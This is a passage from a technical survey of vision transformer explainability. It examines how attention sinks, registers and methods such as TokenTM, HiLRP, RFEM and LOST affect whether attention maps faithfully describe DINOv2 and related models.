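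$$w_j = \frac{\|\tilde{e}_j\|}{\|e_j\|}\cdot\frac{\exp(\cos(e_j, \tilde{e}_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(e_k, \tilde{e}_k))}$$

The first factor in $w_j$ is the change in the token's length, and the second is larger for tokens that keep their direction. TokenTM multiplies the attention to token $j$ by $w_j$ and by the positive part of the gradient, then adds the identity matrix. Unlike rollout, it also accounts for each MLP, multiplying the token's accumulated contributions by $1 + w_j$. TokenTM starts with the lengths of the input tokens and multiplies the matrices of all layers together.

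A high-norm token affects this calculation at the MLP and again at the next attention block. When an MLP adds a vector of length 400 to a token of length 50, the length ratio is 8, which should increase the credit for that patch. But the direction factors add up to 1 over all tokens, so each is about 1/197, and the credit rises by 8/197, or 4%. In the next attention block, the formula divides by the token's new length, which is about eight times the old one. On balance, TokenTM therefore suppresses high-norm tokens, even those with value vectors of ordinary length. The published formulas leave out layer normalization, so this applies if the software measures $e_j$ before that step. The gradient already contains the value vector, so short values again count twice.

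The researchers ran deletion tests, scored by the area under the accuracy curve, and mask-overlap tests on ImageNet with DeiT, a transformer trained on labels:

| Method | Brightest removed first (lower is better) | Dimmest removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 25.44 | 48.70 | 36.36 |
| Rollout | 32.34 | 43.23 | 39.43 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 19.00 | 57.48 | 61.02 |
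| GAE | 15.88 | 57.53 | 61.56 |
| TokenTM | 15.75 | 58.12 | 64.22 |

All three methods that use gradients did much better than plain attention, but TokenTM improved on GAE by only 0.13 and 0.59 points in the removal tests. Rollout did worse than plain attention here but better in Chefer and colleagues' tests on another label-trained model.

A second experiment, on ViT-Base, added the parts of TokenTM one at a time. Combining all layers raised the overlap from 33.42 to 58.34, adding the length ratio raised it to 59.59, and adding the direction factor raised it to 60.29. In the test that removes the brightest pixels first, combining layers lowered the score from 31.95 to 16.98, and adding both the length ratio and the direction factor lowered it only to 16.18. In both tests, more than 90% of the gain came from combining layers, not from the two corrections that would affect a high-norm token.

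### Relevance that adds up to the prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the inputs. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a sum of 10, they receive 60% and 40% of the sum's relevance. When every step follows this rule, the relevance in each layer adds up to the class score. This property is called conservation, and the methods described so far lack it.

Attention is difficult for LRP because the attention weights and the values both depend on the image. AttnLRP, a method from 2024 whose rules Nishankar and colleagues set out in their benchmark of explanation methods, gives half of the relevance to each. It then approximates softmax by a straight line at the current scores. With the derivative of softmax filled in, the relevance of score $z_i$ is

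$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

This can make a sink very prominent. Suppose a head's output has a relevance of 1, so the attention weights together receive 0.5. A sink has 0.6 of the attention, a score of 5 and a value vector so short that its weight receives only 0.025. The relevance of its score is then 5 × (0.025 − 0.6 × 0.5), or about −1.4, which is larger in magnitude than the relevance of the head's whole output. A dog patch with 0.1 of the attention and half of the weights' relevance gets about +0.6.

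The negative sign makes some sense, since a sink takes attention away from the dog. But the size of $R_{z_i}$ depends on the raw score, so adding the same number to every score changes it even though the attention weights stay the same. The sign is also easy to lose when a map is visualized. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so a sink with strongly negative relevance would look like strong evidence for the class. How much of this relevance reaches the sink's own patch depends on the layers below.

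*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance through the values. A NOP-like sink therefore gets almost no relevance, while a broadcast-like sink gets relevance for its share of the output. In the paper's comparison, this method preserved 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule. However, its map again ignores how tokens compete for attention. AttnLRP also did better at locating the object on ViT-Base, where its brightest point fell on the object in 78% of images, compared with 70% for HiLRP.

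HiLRP also propagates relevance back through the MLPs, which rollout leaves out. An MLP processes each token separately, so the relevance stays at the same position. HiLRP can therefore still attribute information that the network stores in a sky token to the sky, unless earlier attention layers move the relevance elsewhere or the network's constant terms absorb it.

HiLRP is mainly meant to extend LRP to architectures such as Swin and PVT, which merge patches or restrict attention. When the researchers applied AttnLRP to five such models without new rules, the relevance at the input summed to zero in four of them and to 3.08 times the class score in the fifth. The brightest point still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images, so a map can look right even when its values don't add up to the class score. HiLRP's own totals ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the class score, which left part of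 the prediction unexplained in every model.

Conservation constrains only the total, so a map that gave the entire class score to one patch of sky would satisfy it. The researchers therefore also compared HiLRP with estimated Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing an image region over many orderings of the regions. On Swin, the rank correlation with these values was 0.528 for HiLRP and 0.515 for Grad-CAM, which weights the network's late feature maps by gradients. The difference is within the margin of error, as it is on PVT. HiLRP was clearly better only on an EfficientViT model, which uses a form of attention without softmax. There the correlation was 0.417 for HiLRP and 0.077 for Grad-CAM.

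### A faithfulness score close to chance

The researchers chose these tests because they had lost confidence in Faithfulness Correlation, a common metric. It measures whether masking a random set of image features lowers the model's output more when the map gives that set more total importance. Across 118 combinations of model and method, average scores ranged only from −0.072 to +0.085, while scores for individual images typically had a standard deviation of 0.23. The researchers concluded that the metric was indistinguishable from noise, which they attributed to the robustness of modern transformers to masking.

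The earlier benchmark, also by Nishankar and colleagues, reported the same range. A statistical test across eight models found no consistent differences between methods (p = 0.57). This supports the conclusion that the metric, as they used it, can't rank the methods.

The explanation is less convincing. The benchmark used 20 random sets per image, and the correlation between two unrelated quantities over 20 pairs has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. Chance alone therefore accounts for the spread between images. Each set also had only 224 features, less than half a percent of the pixels in a 224×224 image. A convolutional network scored near zero too, which suggests that the test's settings are at least as likely a cause as the transformer architecture. More and larger sets might separate the methods.

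### Filtering out ordinary attention

RFEM, the method in *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025), keeps only unusually strong attention. It computes a separate rollout for each head position by multiplying the attention matrices at that position across the layers. In each rollout, it sets entries at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean to 1 and all others to 0. It then adds up the filtered maps, weighting each by the largest entry it had before filtering.

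This is risky if a model has sinks, because a sink is by definition unusually strong. In the earlier rollout example with a sink in all 12 layers, the sink ended at 118 times the average and a dog patch at 1.48 times. The standard deviation is about 8.4 times the average, so with $K$ = 1 the cutoff is 9.4 times the average, and only the sink passes. If the sink is active only in the upper six layers, it ends at 2.8 times the average and the dog patch at 1.01. The cutoff is then about 1.13, so again only the sink passes.

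RFEM's weighting makes this worse because it would amplify a strong sink. A head with a sink at 0.6 counts 30 times as much as a head whose largest entry is 0.02, even if the second head clearly outlines the dog. A class-specific version multiplies attention by its gradient before the rollout, which should shrink sinks with short value vectors before they reach the filter.

RFEM nevertheless did slightly better than rollout in the researchers' tests. When the brightest pixels were removed first from photographs of Mexican buildings, RFEM scored 0.323 and rollout 0.345, where lower is better. The class-specific version scored 0.282. On more crowded scenes, the three were almost equal, at 0.323, 0.324 and 0.321. RFEM's maps also correlated more closely than rollout's with records of where people looked (0.450 against 0.410 on the buildings), but this measures plausibility. These results would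 be surprising if the models had strong sinks in the image, so the sinks may have been weak or absent.

### Testing the corrections on the artifacts themselves

The tests of TokenTM, HiLRP and RFEM compare whole maps without singling out the high-norm tokens, so an improvement over plain attention does not show that a method treats artifacts correctly. The improvement may come from combining layers or from using the chosen class. Overlap with objects is especially ambiguous evidence, because Nishankar and colleagues found that a fixed bright blob in the centre, which ignores the image, beat every method in their comparison on two overlap measures. Since artifacts are more common near the border, a method could score higher on these measures just by dimming the edges.

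Researchers could run a more specific test with the test-time registers of Jiang and colleagues, by comparing a method's maps before and after the sinks move out of the image. If the method already discounts sinks that pass on little, its map should stay nearly the same, while the plain attention map loses its bright spots. For broadcast-like sinks, researchers could compare the score a method gives each sink with the change in the class score when they set that sink's value to zero.

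*Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) measures effects directly by removing random regions of tokens inside the encoder and recording how the prediction changes. This requires no assumption about the length of value vectors. But removing a region that contains a sink also shifts the attention the sink received to other tokens, so a large change could come from either the lost content or the redistributed attention. Setting the value vectors to zero while leaving the attention weights unchanged would separate the two.

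## How well the maps find objects after artifacts are removed

Registers take the attention sinks out of the image, so the bright background spots disappear from the attention map. To test whether the cleaner maps also locate objects better, researchers have turned them into masks and compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines. They have also rerun LOST, the object-finding method that first exposed the artifacts.

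### Taking the sinks out of the image

Darcet and colleagues train the network with learned tokens, called registers, added to the sequence after the patch embedding. The high norms then occur only in the registers, which the attention map leaves out. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2, but the researchers used four, which add less than 2% to the computation. The registers barely changed the local information in normal patch tokens. Probes predicted the tokens' positions with 66.3% accuracy in a model without registers and 65.8% in one with four, and the pixel reconstruction errors were 15.9 and 16.0.

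Jiang and colleagues instead move the register neurons' activations to an extra token in an already trained network, which avoids the differences that separate training runs can introduce.

Both kinds of register slightly improve the patch features. On ADE20k, a benchmark where a linear classifier labels every part of a scene, trained registers raised DINOv2's score from 46.6 to 47.9 in Darcet and colleagues' experiments. Jiang and colleagues measured 48.2 without registers and 49.1 with either kind. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III gained at most 0.2 points. Small gains make sense if registers mainly repair the few percent of patches that had lost their local content. However, these scores are computed from the patch tokens without using the class token's attention.

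### Attention maps as masks

To test the attention maps themselves, Chefer and colleagues keep every pixel that is brighter than the map's average and compare the resulting mask with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Jiang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the same 4,276 ImageNet images, using the class token's last-layer attention averaged over heads:

| Model | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
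|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| DINOv2 with a test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| OpenCLIP with a test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 | 82.1 |

The test-time register made DINOv2's maps look much cleaner but hardly changed their scores. It raised OpenCLIP's mean IoU by 5.3 points but lowered its pixel accuracy by 1.8 points. DINOv2 with trained registers had the best pixel accuracy in the table but the worst mean IoU.

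Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the mask assigns correctly to object or background. IoU compares only the areas that the mask or the object covers:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{n}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $TP$ counts object pixels inside the mask, $FP$ background pixels inside it, $FN$ object pixels outside it and $TN$ background pixels outside it. Correctly excluded background raises accuracy but does not appear in the formula for IoU. In an invented image of 256 patches, 50 of them on a dog, the two scores can rank masks in opposite orders:

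| Mask | Dog patches included | Background patches included | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 80.5% | 0% |
| Small | 10 | 0 | 84.4% | 20% |
| Medium | 20 | 30 | 76.6% | 25% |
| Large | 40 | 54 | 75.0% | 38.5% |

The small mask has the best accuracy because it contains no background, even though it leaves out four fifths of the dog. The large mask has 20 more dog patches and 24 more background patches than the medium mask, so its IoU is higher and its accuracy is lower, as in OpenCLIP. The DINOv2 model with trained registers may have the opposite pattern, with masks that cover less of both the object and the background.

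The third score, mean average precision (mAP), needs no cutoff. It is high when object pixels rank above background pixels in brightness. The test-time register raised it by 0.5 points in DINOv2 and 2.9 in OpenCLIP, while the model with trained registers scored 1.6 points below the original.

It is unclear how the mean IoU in these results was averaged. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, used the same images and averaged the IoU of the object and the IoU of the background. That average is always at least half the pixel accuracy, because even a mask that misses the object completely has an object IoU of 0 and a background IoU equal to the accuracy. An accuracy of 91.4 would therefore require a mean IoU of at least 45.7, but the table has 33.9.

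IoU for the object alone, pooled over all the images, doesn't fit the reported figures either, because those for trained registers would imply that objects fill at most 13% of the total area, while those for OpenCLIP with a test-time register would imply at least 17%. Jiang and colleagues may have averaged the object's IoU image by image, which gives small objects more influence, or used different cutoffs for the two scores. Either way, their numbers are not comparable with the 46.4 that Chefer and colleagues reported for the plain attention map of a label-trained ViT-Base.

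### Why a much cleaner map can score about the same

A cutoff at the average can hide the effect of artifacts. In the earlier example with 256 patches, the artifacts make the dog almost invisible to a person, but this cutoff still finds it. Six artifacts took 8% of the attention each, 50 dog patches 0.8% each, and the other background patches 0.06% each. The average is 1/256, or 0.39%, so the mask contains the whole dog and the six artifacts, for an IoU of 50/56, or 89%. Removing the artifacts raises the IoU to 100%. On the same map, Caron and colleagues' 60% rule gave an IoU of 27% before removal and 78% after.

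Stronger artifacts can make this cutoff fail too. If each of the six takes 12.5% of the attention and the other patches split the rest in the same proportions as before, a dog patch gets 0.385%, just below the average of 0.391%. The mask then contains only the artifacts, and its IoU is zero.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that OpenCLIP's maps have more artifacts to begin with, which may explain why OpenCLIP gained more than DINOv2. Removing very large values from a map lowers its average, so more patches pass the cutoff, some on the object and some on the background. This would raise IoU and could lower accuracy, as happened in OpenCLIP. But DINOv2's mAP, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, also rose by only half a point, so most of the disagreement between its maps and the outlines must have causes other than the artifacts that the test-time register removed.

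### Finding objects with LOST

The largest reported improvements come from LOST, which Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, designed for the original DINO. It assumes that an object covers less of the image than the background does, and that patches on the same object have similar features. It represents each patch $p$ by a vector $f_p$, which in the original version joins the patch's keys from all heads of the last layer, and then works in four steps:

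1. Link two patches if the dot product of their vectors is zero or more, and count the links of each patch.
2. Choose the patch with the fewest links as the seed.
3. Take the 100 patches with the fewest links and keep those that are linked to the seed. Call this set $S$.
4. Put patch $q$ in the mask if $\sum_{s \in S} f_q \cdot f_s \ge 0$. Keep the connected region that contains the seed and draw a box around it.

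Suppose 40 of an image's 196 patches are on a dog, six are artifacts in the sky and 150 are other background. If each patch links only to itself and the rest of its group, a dog patch has 40 links, a background patch 150 and an artifact six. An artifact has the fewest links, so the seed is an artifact, $S$ contains only the six artifacts, and the box surrounds one or more of them. If the six were linked like ordinary background, the seed would be on the dog and the box would enclose the dog.

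Artifacts can also distort the result when the seed is correct. Step 4 sums the vectors without normalizing them, so a single long vector in $S$ can outweigh many short ones.

The usual score for LOST, correct localization (CorLoc), is the percentage of images in which the box has an IoU above 0.5 with a labelled box around an object. Darcet and colleagues measured it on two PASCAL VOC datasets and about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They trained each model with and without registers:

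| Model, without and with trained registers | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 26.9 → 42.0 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 13.1 → 32.7 | 10.7 → 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 44.3 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 27.9 |

Jiang and colleagues ran the same method on publicly released models:

| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 25.4 |
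| DINOv2 with a test-time register | 53.8 | 57.9 | 41.9 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 56.2 | 60.2 | 42.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 30.8 | 35.9 | 23.4 |
| OpenCLIP with a test-time register | 30.9 | 35.9 | 23.6 |

The test-time register left DINOv2's weights unchanged but achieved at least 90% of the improvement seen with trained registers on every dataset. This is strong evidence that the sinks caused most of DINOv2's trouble with LOST.

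The two studies' absolute scores are harder to compare. Darcet and colleagues used keys for DINOv2 and values for the other models, while Jiang and colleagues tried keys, queries and values from the last four layers and reported the best result. Both studies also manually added a constant to the similarities, which affects which patches count as linked. The search over features could have helped the unedited DINOv2 avoid its artifacts, but the model still scored more than 20 points lower on VOC 2007 than the edited version.

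Removing artifacts could help OpenCLIP only a little, because its value vectors already filter out most of them. The drop of 1.7 to 3.1 points with trained registers could reflect differences between two training runs, since the test-time register caused no drop. Artifacts don't explain all of DINOv2's deficit, because even with trained registers it scored below the 61.9 that Siméoni and colleagues obtained on VOC 2007 with a small DINO model.

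### LOST does not test the attention map

LOST compares patches with one another and doesn't use the class token's attention. Siméoni and colleagues also tested a method that does. It selects the 60% of patches that receive the most attention from the class token, keeps the largest connected region and draws a box around it. With the best attention head of the same DINO model, this method scored 45.8 on VOC 2007, 16 points less than LOST. Patch features can therefore contain much more information about an object's extent than the attention map does, even in a model known for its clean maps.

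The results of Jiang and colleagues also show that the two tests can give different results for the same model. With trained registers, DINOv2 scored 24 points higher on LOST but 4.4 points lower on the mask test. With a test-time register, OpenCLIP gained 5.3 points on the mask test and 0.1 on LOST. The improvement on LOST is therefore good evidence that removing the sinks repairs patch features that had caused errors in object finding, but weak evidence about whether the class token's attention locates the object better.

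### What overlap can't show

Mask overlap tests only an attention map's plausibility, meaning how closely it matches what a person would mark. Jiang and colleagues use it to argue that test-time registers make attention maps more interpretable, and the overlap supports that claim if "interpretable" means plausible. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy stayed the same, so the register did not make the model better at recognising the objects.

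For the classifier that recognises boats by the water around them, moving the map's brightness onto the boat would improve the overlap score but hide the classifier's reliance on the water. Researchers who choose an explanation method by its overlap score therefore risk choosing one that hides this kind of error.

Removing the sinks can still make it easier to notice when a model relies on the background. In a map with artifacts, a bright patch of water may be a sink or may show that the model used the water. Once the sinks are in a register, the second explanation becomes more likely, though not certain, because background tokens of ordinary norm can also carry information about the whole image, as Shi and colleagues argue. The cleaned map also leaves out the information the class token receives from the registers, and Lappe and Giese found that this matters in large DINOv2 models.

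Even as a measure of plausibility, overlap depends on whether the object is defined by a box or by its exact outline. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the brightest point of Grad-CAM's map for a Swin model fell inside the object's box in nearly every image, but only 51% of the map's total brightness lay inside the exact outline. None of the gradient-based or Grad-CAM-style methods they scored against exact outlines exceeded 60% on any model, while a random map would average 18%.

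### No deletion test with and without registers

A deletion test would be more relevant to faithfulness, but no published one seems to compare the attention maps of a model with and without registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* evaluated the cleaner maps by visual inspection and otherwise measured classification accuracy. Recent deletion studies compare explanation methods instead. *What Helps---and What Hurts* reports ImageNet scores of 0.269 for rollout and 0.382 for its own method, where higher is better. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares methods on two ViT-Base models with different patch sizes, and *DAVE* compares them on models including DeiT-III, which is known to have artifacts.

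*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines deletion with insertion, which reveals the most important pixels first and should raise the model's confidence quickly if the map is right. It subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It also repeats the evaluation with different ways of altering the pixels, because the choice can affect the scores. A test of registers would need such precautions too.

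The usual deletion score might hardly change even if registers removed every artifact. Suppose a map of 256 patches ranks six artifacts first and the other patches in the correct order, and the pixels beneath the artifacts don't matter to the model. Accuracy then stays at its starting level for the first six deletions. If it starts at 80%, the artifacts increase the area under the curve by at most 6/256 × 80, or 1.9 points. That is about half the difference between plain attention and rollout in Chefer and colleagues' test.

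The clearest evidence would come from removing the first few patches, when a map with artifacts should do no better than one that ranks random background patches first. Chefer and colleagues' version of the test measures accuracy only after 10% of the pixels have been removed, and by then all six artifacts are gone.

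## Clean maps that misstate the output in large DINOv2 models

Researchers can test a cleaned map without deleting any pixels. The last attention block computes the class token's output as a sum over tokens, so they can compare the patches' part of the sum with the whole. Lappe and Giese did this for DINOv2 models with registers. The patches' part closely matched the whole in the small and base models but not in the large and giant ones, even though the giant model's maps look clean.

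### The part of the sum that a map shows

With registers in the sequence, the class token's attention output has two parts:

$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

This formula, from Lappe and Giese, omits the class token's attention to itself. An attention map shows only the weights in the first sum, because registers don't correspond to any position in the image.

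Suppose the class token gives 90% of its attention to the patches in one image and 10% in another. In both images, 50 dog patches evenly split 80% of the attention that goes to patches. Each dog patch then has a weight of 1.44% in the first image and 0.16% in the second. Once each map is scaled to its own largest weight, the two can look the same.

Lappe and Giese measured these shares in the released DINOv2 models with registers, which come in four sizes: small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). They used photographs from COCO and averaged the last layer's attention over heads. The class token attended mainly to patches in the small and base models, but gave more attention to registers in the two larger ones. In the giant model, the shares varied widely between images, with the class token attending mostly to patches for some and almost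 ignoring them for others.

Registers may receive a large share of attention without determining the output, because their value vectors could be short or the registers could supply the same information as the patches. Lappe and Giese therefore also compared the outputs.

### Comparing the patches' output with the full output

They zeroed the class token's last-layer attention to the registers to get an output based only on patches, then did the reverse to get one based only on registers. Both outputs exclude the residual connection, which they studied separately.

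To compare these outputs with the unaltered one, they used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors represent the same images as similar to each other. Let each row of $X$ hold the full output for one image and each row of $Y$ the patch-based output for the same image, with the average over images subtracted from both. The matrix $XX^\top$ then contains the dot product of every pair of images, and

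$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Rotating all the vectors together or scaling them all by the same factor does not change it.

In a toy example with four images, each output is a single number:

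| Image | From registers | From patches | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog outdoors | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Car indoors | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Car outdoors | −3 | −1 | −4 |

When each part is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Here, its value with the full output is 0.9 for the registers' part and 0.1 for the patches' part. The patches still separate indoor from outdoor scenes, but a map of their weights would show nothing about how the model distinguishes dogs from cars.

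For the small and base models, the patch-based output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match worsened as the models got larger, and in the giant model the register-based output was closer to the full output than the patch-based output. The pattern was the same for ImageNet photographs.

Lappe and Giese also ran a one-shot classification test. They drew one training image and one test image at random for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained a classifier on the full outputs for the training images. They gave it the patch-based or register-based outputs for the test images and checked whether the right class was among its top five guesses. The classifier did poorly on the patch-based outputs of the large and giant models. Lappe and Giese conclude that the class token in these models does not get its class information from the patch features.

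That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the classifier was trained only on full outputs. Suppose the patches contribute 1 for every dog and −1 for every car, while the registers add 10 to every image. The full outputs are 11 and 9, so the classifier learns to separate them at 10. Given the patch-based outputs, 1 and −1, it labels everything a car, even though all the class information came from the patches. Training a second classifier on patch-based outputs would show whether they contain the information. CKA avoids this problem because it subtracts the average first, and in this example it would be 1.

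For one image in the paper, the giant model with registers produced a clean attention map, but the cosine similarity between the patch-based output and the full output was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost at right angles. Lappe and Giese say that not every image shows so large a gap. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to contributions that are the same for every image. If the patches contribute the vector (0, 1) and the registers add (10, 0) to every image, the similarity is only about 0.1, although the registers contribute nothing specific to the image. The CKA results are therefore better evidence than this example.

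### The class token's own earlier content

Information can also bypass the last-layer patches in a model without registers. The class token is in the sequence from the first layer, so it can collect information about the image long before the last one. The residual connection then adds this earlier content to the output of the last attention block:

$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + a_{\mathrm{CLS}} v_{\mathrm{CLS}} + o_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{\text{prev}}$$

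The last term has no attention weight, so no attention map includes it. For example, if the class token enters the last layer with length 100 and attention adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to it, the class token's direction changes by only 11 degrees. Even a perfectly accurate map would then describe only a small correction. If the lengths were swapped, the direction would change by 79 degrees.

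Lappe and Giese examined the original DINOv2 models, without registers, to see which case applies. Judging by vector lengths, both the patches and the earlier content contributed substantially to the output in the small, base and large models. The direction of the class token also changed sharply in the last layer of these models. In the giant model, the vector for the earlier content was much longer than the vector for the patches' contribution. The class token approached its final direction gradually and had nearly reached it one layer before the end.

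A few very large entries can dominate a vector's length, so Lappe and Giese also used CKA here. In the larger models, the patches' contribution again did not reproduce the full output, even though it included any high-norm patch tokens.

Lappe and Giese suggest that the largest models have more capacity than their training task requires, so they can finish most of the image summary before the last layer and store it in a few tokens. The results fit this hypothesis but don't confirm it. It is also unclear how the two routes interact. The comparisons with registers left out the residual connection, so they concern the output of the last attention block rather than the finished summary. If the class token in the giant model with registers is also nearly finished before the last layer, the model's map explains even less of the summary than those comparisons suggest.

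### What the result does not rule out

Anything a register or the class token holds about a particular image must have come from the patches in earlier layers, directly or through other tokens. So the giant model may rely heavily on the patches that show a dog but collect their information before the last layer. The result counts against the last-layer map, but a relevance method that follows values through the registers could still trace the output back to those patches, and so could an experiment that drops patches at the input.

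Another possible objection is that cutting attention puts the network in a state it never met in training. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* shows how misleading such interventions can be. Its researchers changed the registers after every layer in DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, then classified ImageNet photographs with a linear probe on the class token:

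| Accuracy of the probe | DINOv2 with registers, small | DINOv2 with registers, base | DINOv3, small | DINOv3, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.3% | 74.5% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Registers set to zero | 48.4% | 55.2% | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Registers set to their averages | 67.0% | 74.5% | 62.1% | 73.4% |
| Registers taken from other images | 67.8% | 74.7% | 62.0% | 73.4% |

The probe works as well with registers from other images as with the originals, so it needs registers with realistic values, but those values don't have to come from the same image. The same was true for matching patches between images and for segmentation. Setting the registers to zero does enough damage to make them look essential. The damage occurs because zeros change the attention patterns, and the change grows from layer to layer.

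The objection is weaker against Lappe and Giese because they changed only the class token's attention in the last layer, so the disturbance could not build up through later layers. Splitting a sum into two parts also doesn't create an unfamiliar state unless another component has to process one part alone. That happens in the one-shot test, where a classifier trained on full outputs receives partial ones, which is another reason to give that test less weight.

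The replacement experiment is also consistent with Lappe and Giese's findings for the small and base models. If the class token's output comes almost entirely from patches, exchanging the registers between images should do little harm. Any disagreement concerns the giant model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* fixed all four of the giant model's registers at their averages without any loss of accuracy, yet Lappe and Giese found that the registers' contribution resembled the full output more than the patches' contribution did.

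Both findings can be true if class information reaches the classifier by other routes. One such route is the average of the patch tokens, which DINOv2's standard classifier takes as input along with the class token.

In the giant model, where attention to the registers varies so much, some of the CKA alignment between the registers' contribution and the full output could come from changes in attention weight rather than from image content in the registers. Suppose a register has the same value vector for every image but receives 5% of the attention in one image and 90% in another. Its contribution then varies in length, and subtracting the average does not remove that variation. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the registers another image's value vectors in the last layer, keeping the attention weights the same, and recomputing the alignment, but no one seems to have published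 this test.

### How far registers restore the maps

Darcet and colleagues wrote that "register tokens enable interpretable attention maps in all vision transformers". Their experiments support part of this claim, since the artifacts disappeared. The cleaned map also accurately shows how the class token divides its last-layer attention among the patches. But Darcet and colleagues did not test whether the patches' contribution resembles the model's output.

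In the small and base DINOv2 models, the patches account for most of the output of the last attention block, so the map describes most of what that block computed. However, Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in these two sizes. Within this family, registers therefore clean the maps in the larger models, where the patches no longer account for most of the output.

Lappe and Giese tested only DINOv2, so it is unclear whether the same holds for other models. There seems to be no published CKA test of this kind for OpenCLIP, DeiT-III or DINOv3. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have artifacts even at base size, so a base-size version of either with registers might have a map that is both cleaner and faithful to the last attention block.

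The evidence on DINOv3 is indirect and comes from its small and base versions. In the small version, 29.1% of the class token's last-layer attention goes to registers, compared with 17.9% in the small DINOv2 model. *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* reports that one register gets 21.1%, yet a probe on that register classifies only 3.0% of images correctly. A probe on another register, which gets much less attention, classifies 50.1% correctly. So the class token can attend strongly to a register that holds almost no readable class information, which makes attention share a poor measure of what registers contribute.

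Probes on the class token were barely better than chance in the small DINOv2 and DINOv3 models until the last few layers, when accuracy rose steeply. This fits the sharp change in direction that Lappe and Giese saw at the end of the smaller models. It also suggests that late-layer maps are reasonable to examine in a small DINOv3 model. The 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model, which is much larger than any DINOv2 model, would be the most informative to test.

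### Patch tokens that show the object anyway

The class token's failure to draw on the last-layer patches does not mean that those patches lack information about the object. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested the patch tokens directly. They treated each one as if it were the class token, applied the model's classifier to it and recorded its score for the image's true class. They then counted the images in which patches on the object scored higher on average than patches in the background:

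| DINOv2 model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Base | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| Large | 63.5% | 41.1% |
| Giant | 75.6% | 96.8% |

With registers, the giant model does almost as well as the small one. Its patch tokens evidently mark the object, even though the last attention block's output doesn't reflect them well. A map of these scores could therefore correctly show where the model represents a dog while the attention map still poorly explains how the class token formed its summary.

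The large model shows the opposite change. With registers, the background scored higher than the object in more than half of the images. Without registers, the large model did worse on animals than on other objects. Neither size nor the presence of registers is enough to predict whether a model's patch scores will be higher on the object than on the background.

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a model's output does not determine what its patch tokens look like. They built a one-layer transformer that classifies a row of $N$ numbers, one of which is the object and the rest background noise. Its value matrix is $(N+1)\alpha$ times the identity matrix. They chose the remaining weights so that the class token computes the best possible classifier and gives the same class scores for every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$. On average, the object's token scores higher for the true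 class than the background does when $\alpha$ is positive, and lower when $\alpha$ is −1 or less. The difference disappears as $\alpha$ grows very large in either direction.

A training loss that depends only on the class scores is the same for each of these versions, so training doesn't necessarily push a network toward patch tokens that show the object. The proof covers patch scores in a toy model, not attention maps. But it makes the differences in patch behavior between models in the same family less surprising, since models can classify well despite them.

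### Designing models whose maps describe the output

Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers. A class token added only at the last layer would start out the same for every image, so it would have to get all image-specific information from the patches in that layer. The network would also need some way to stop patches from storing global information, for which Lappe and Giese point to methods such as SINDER.

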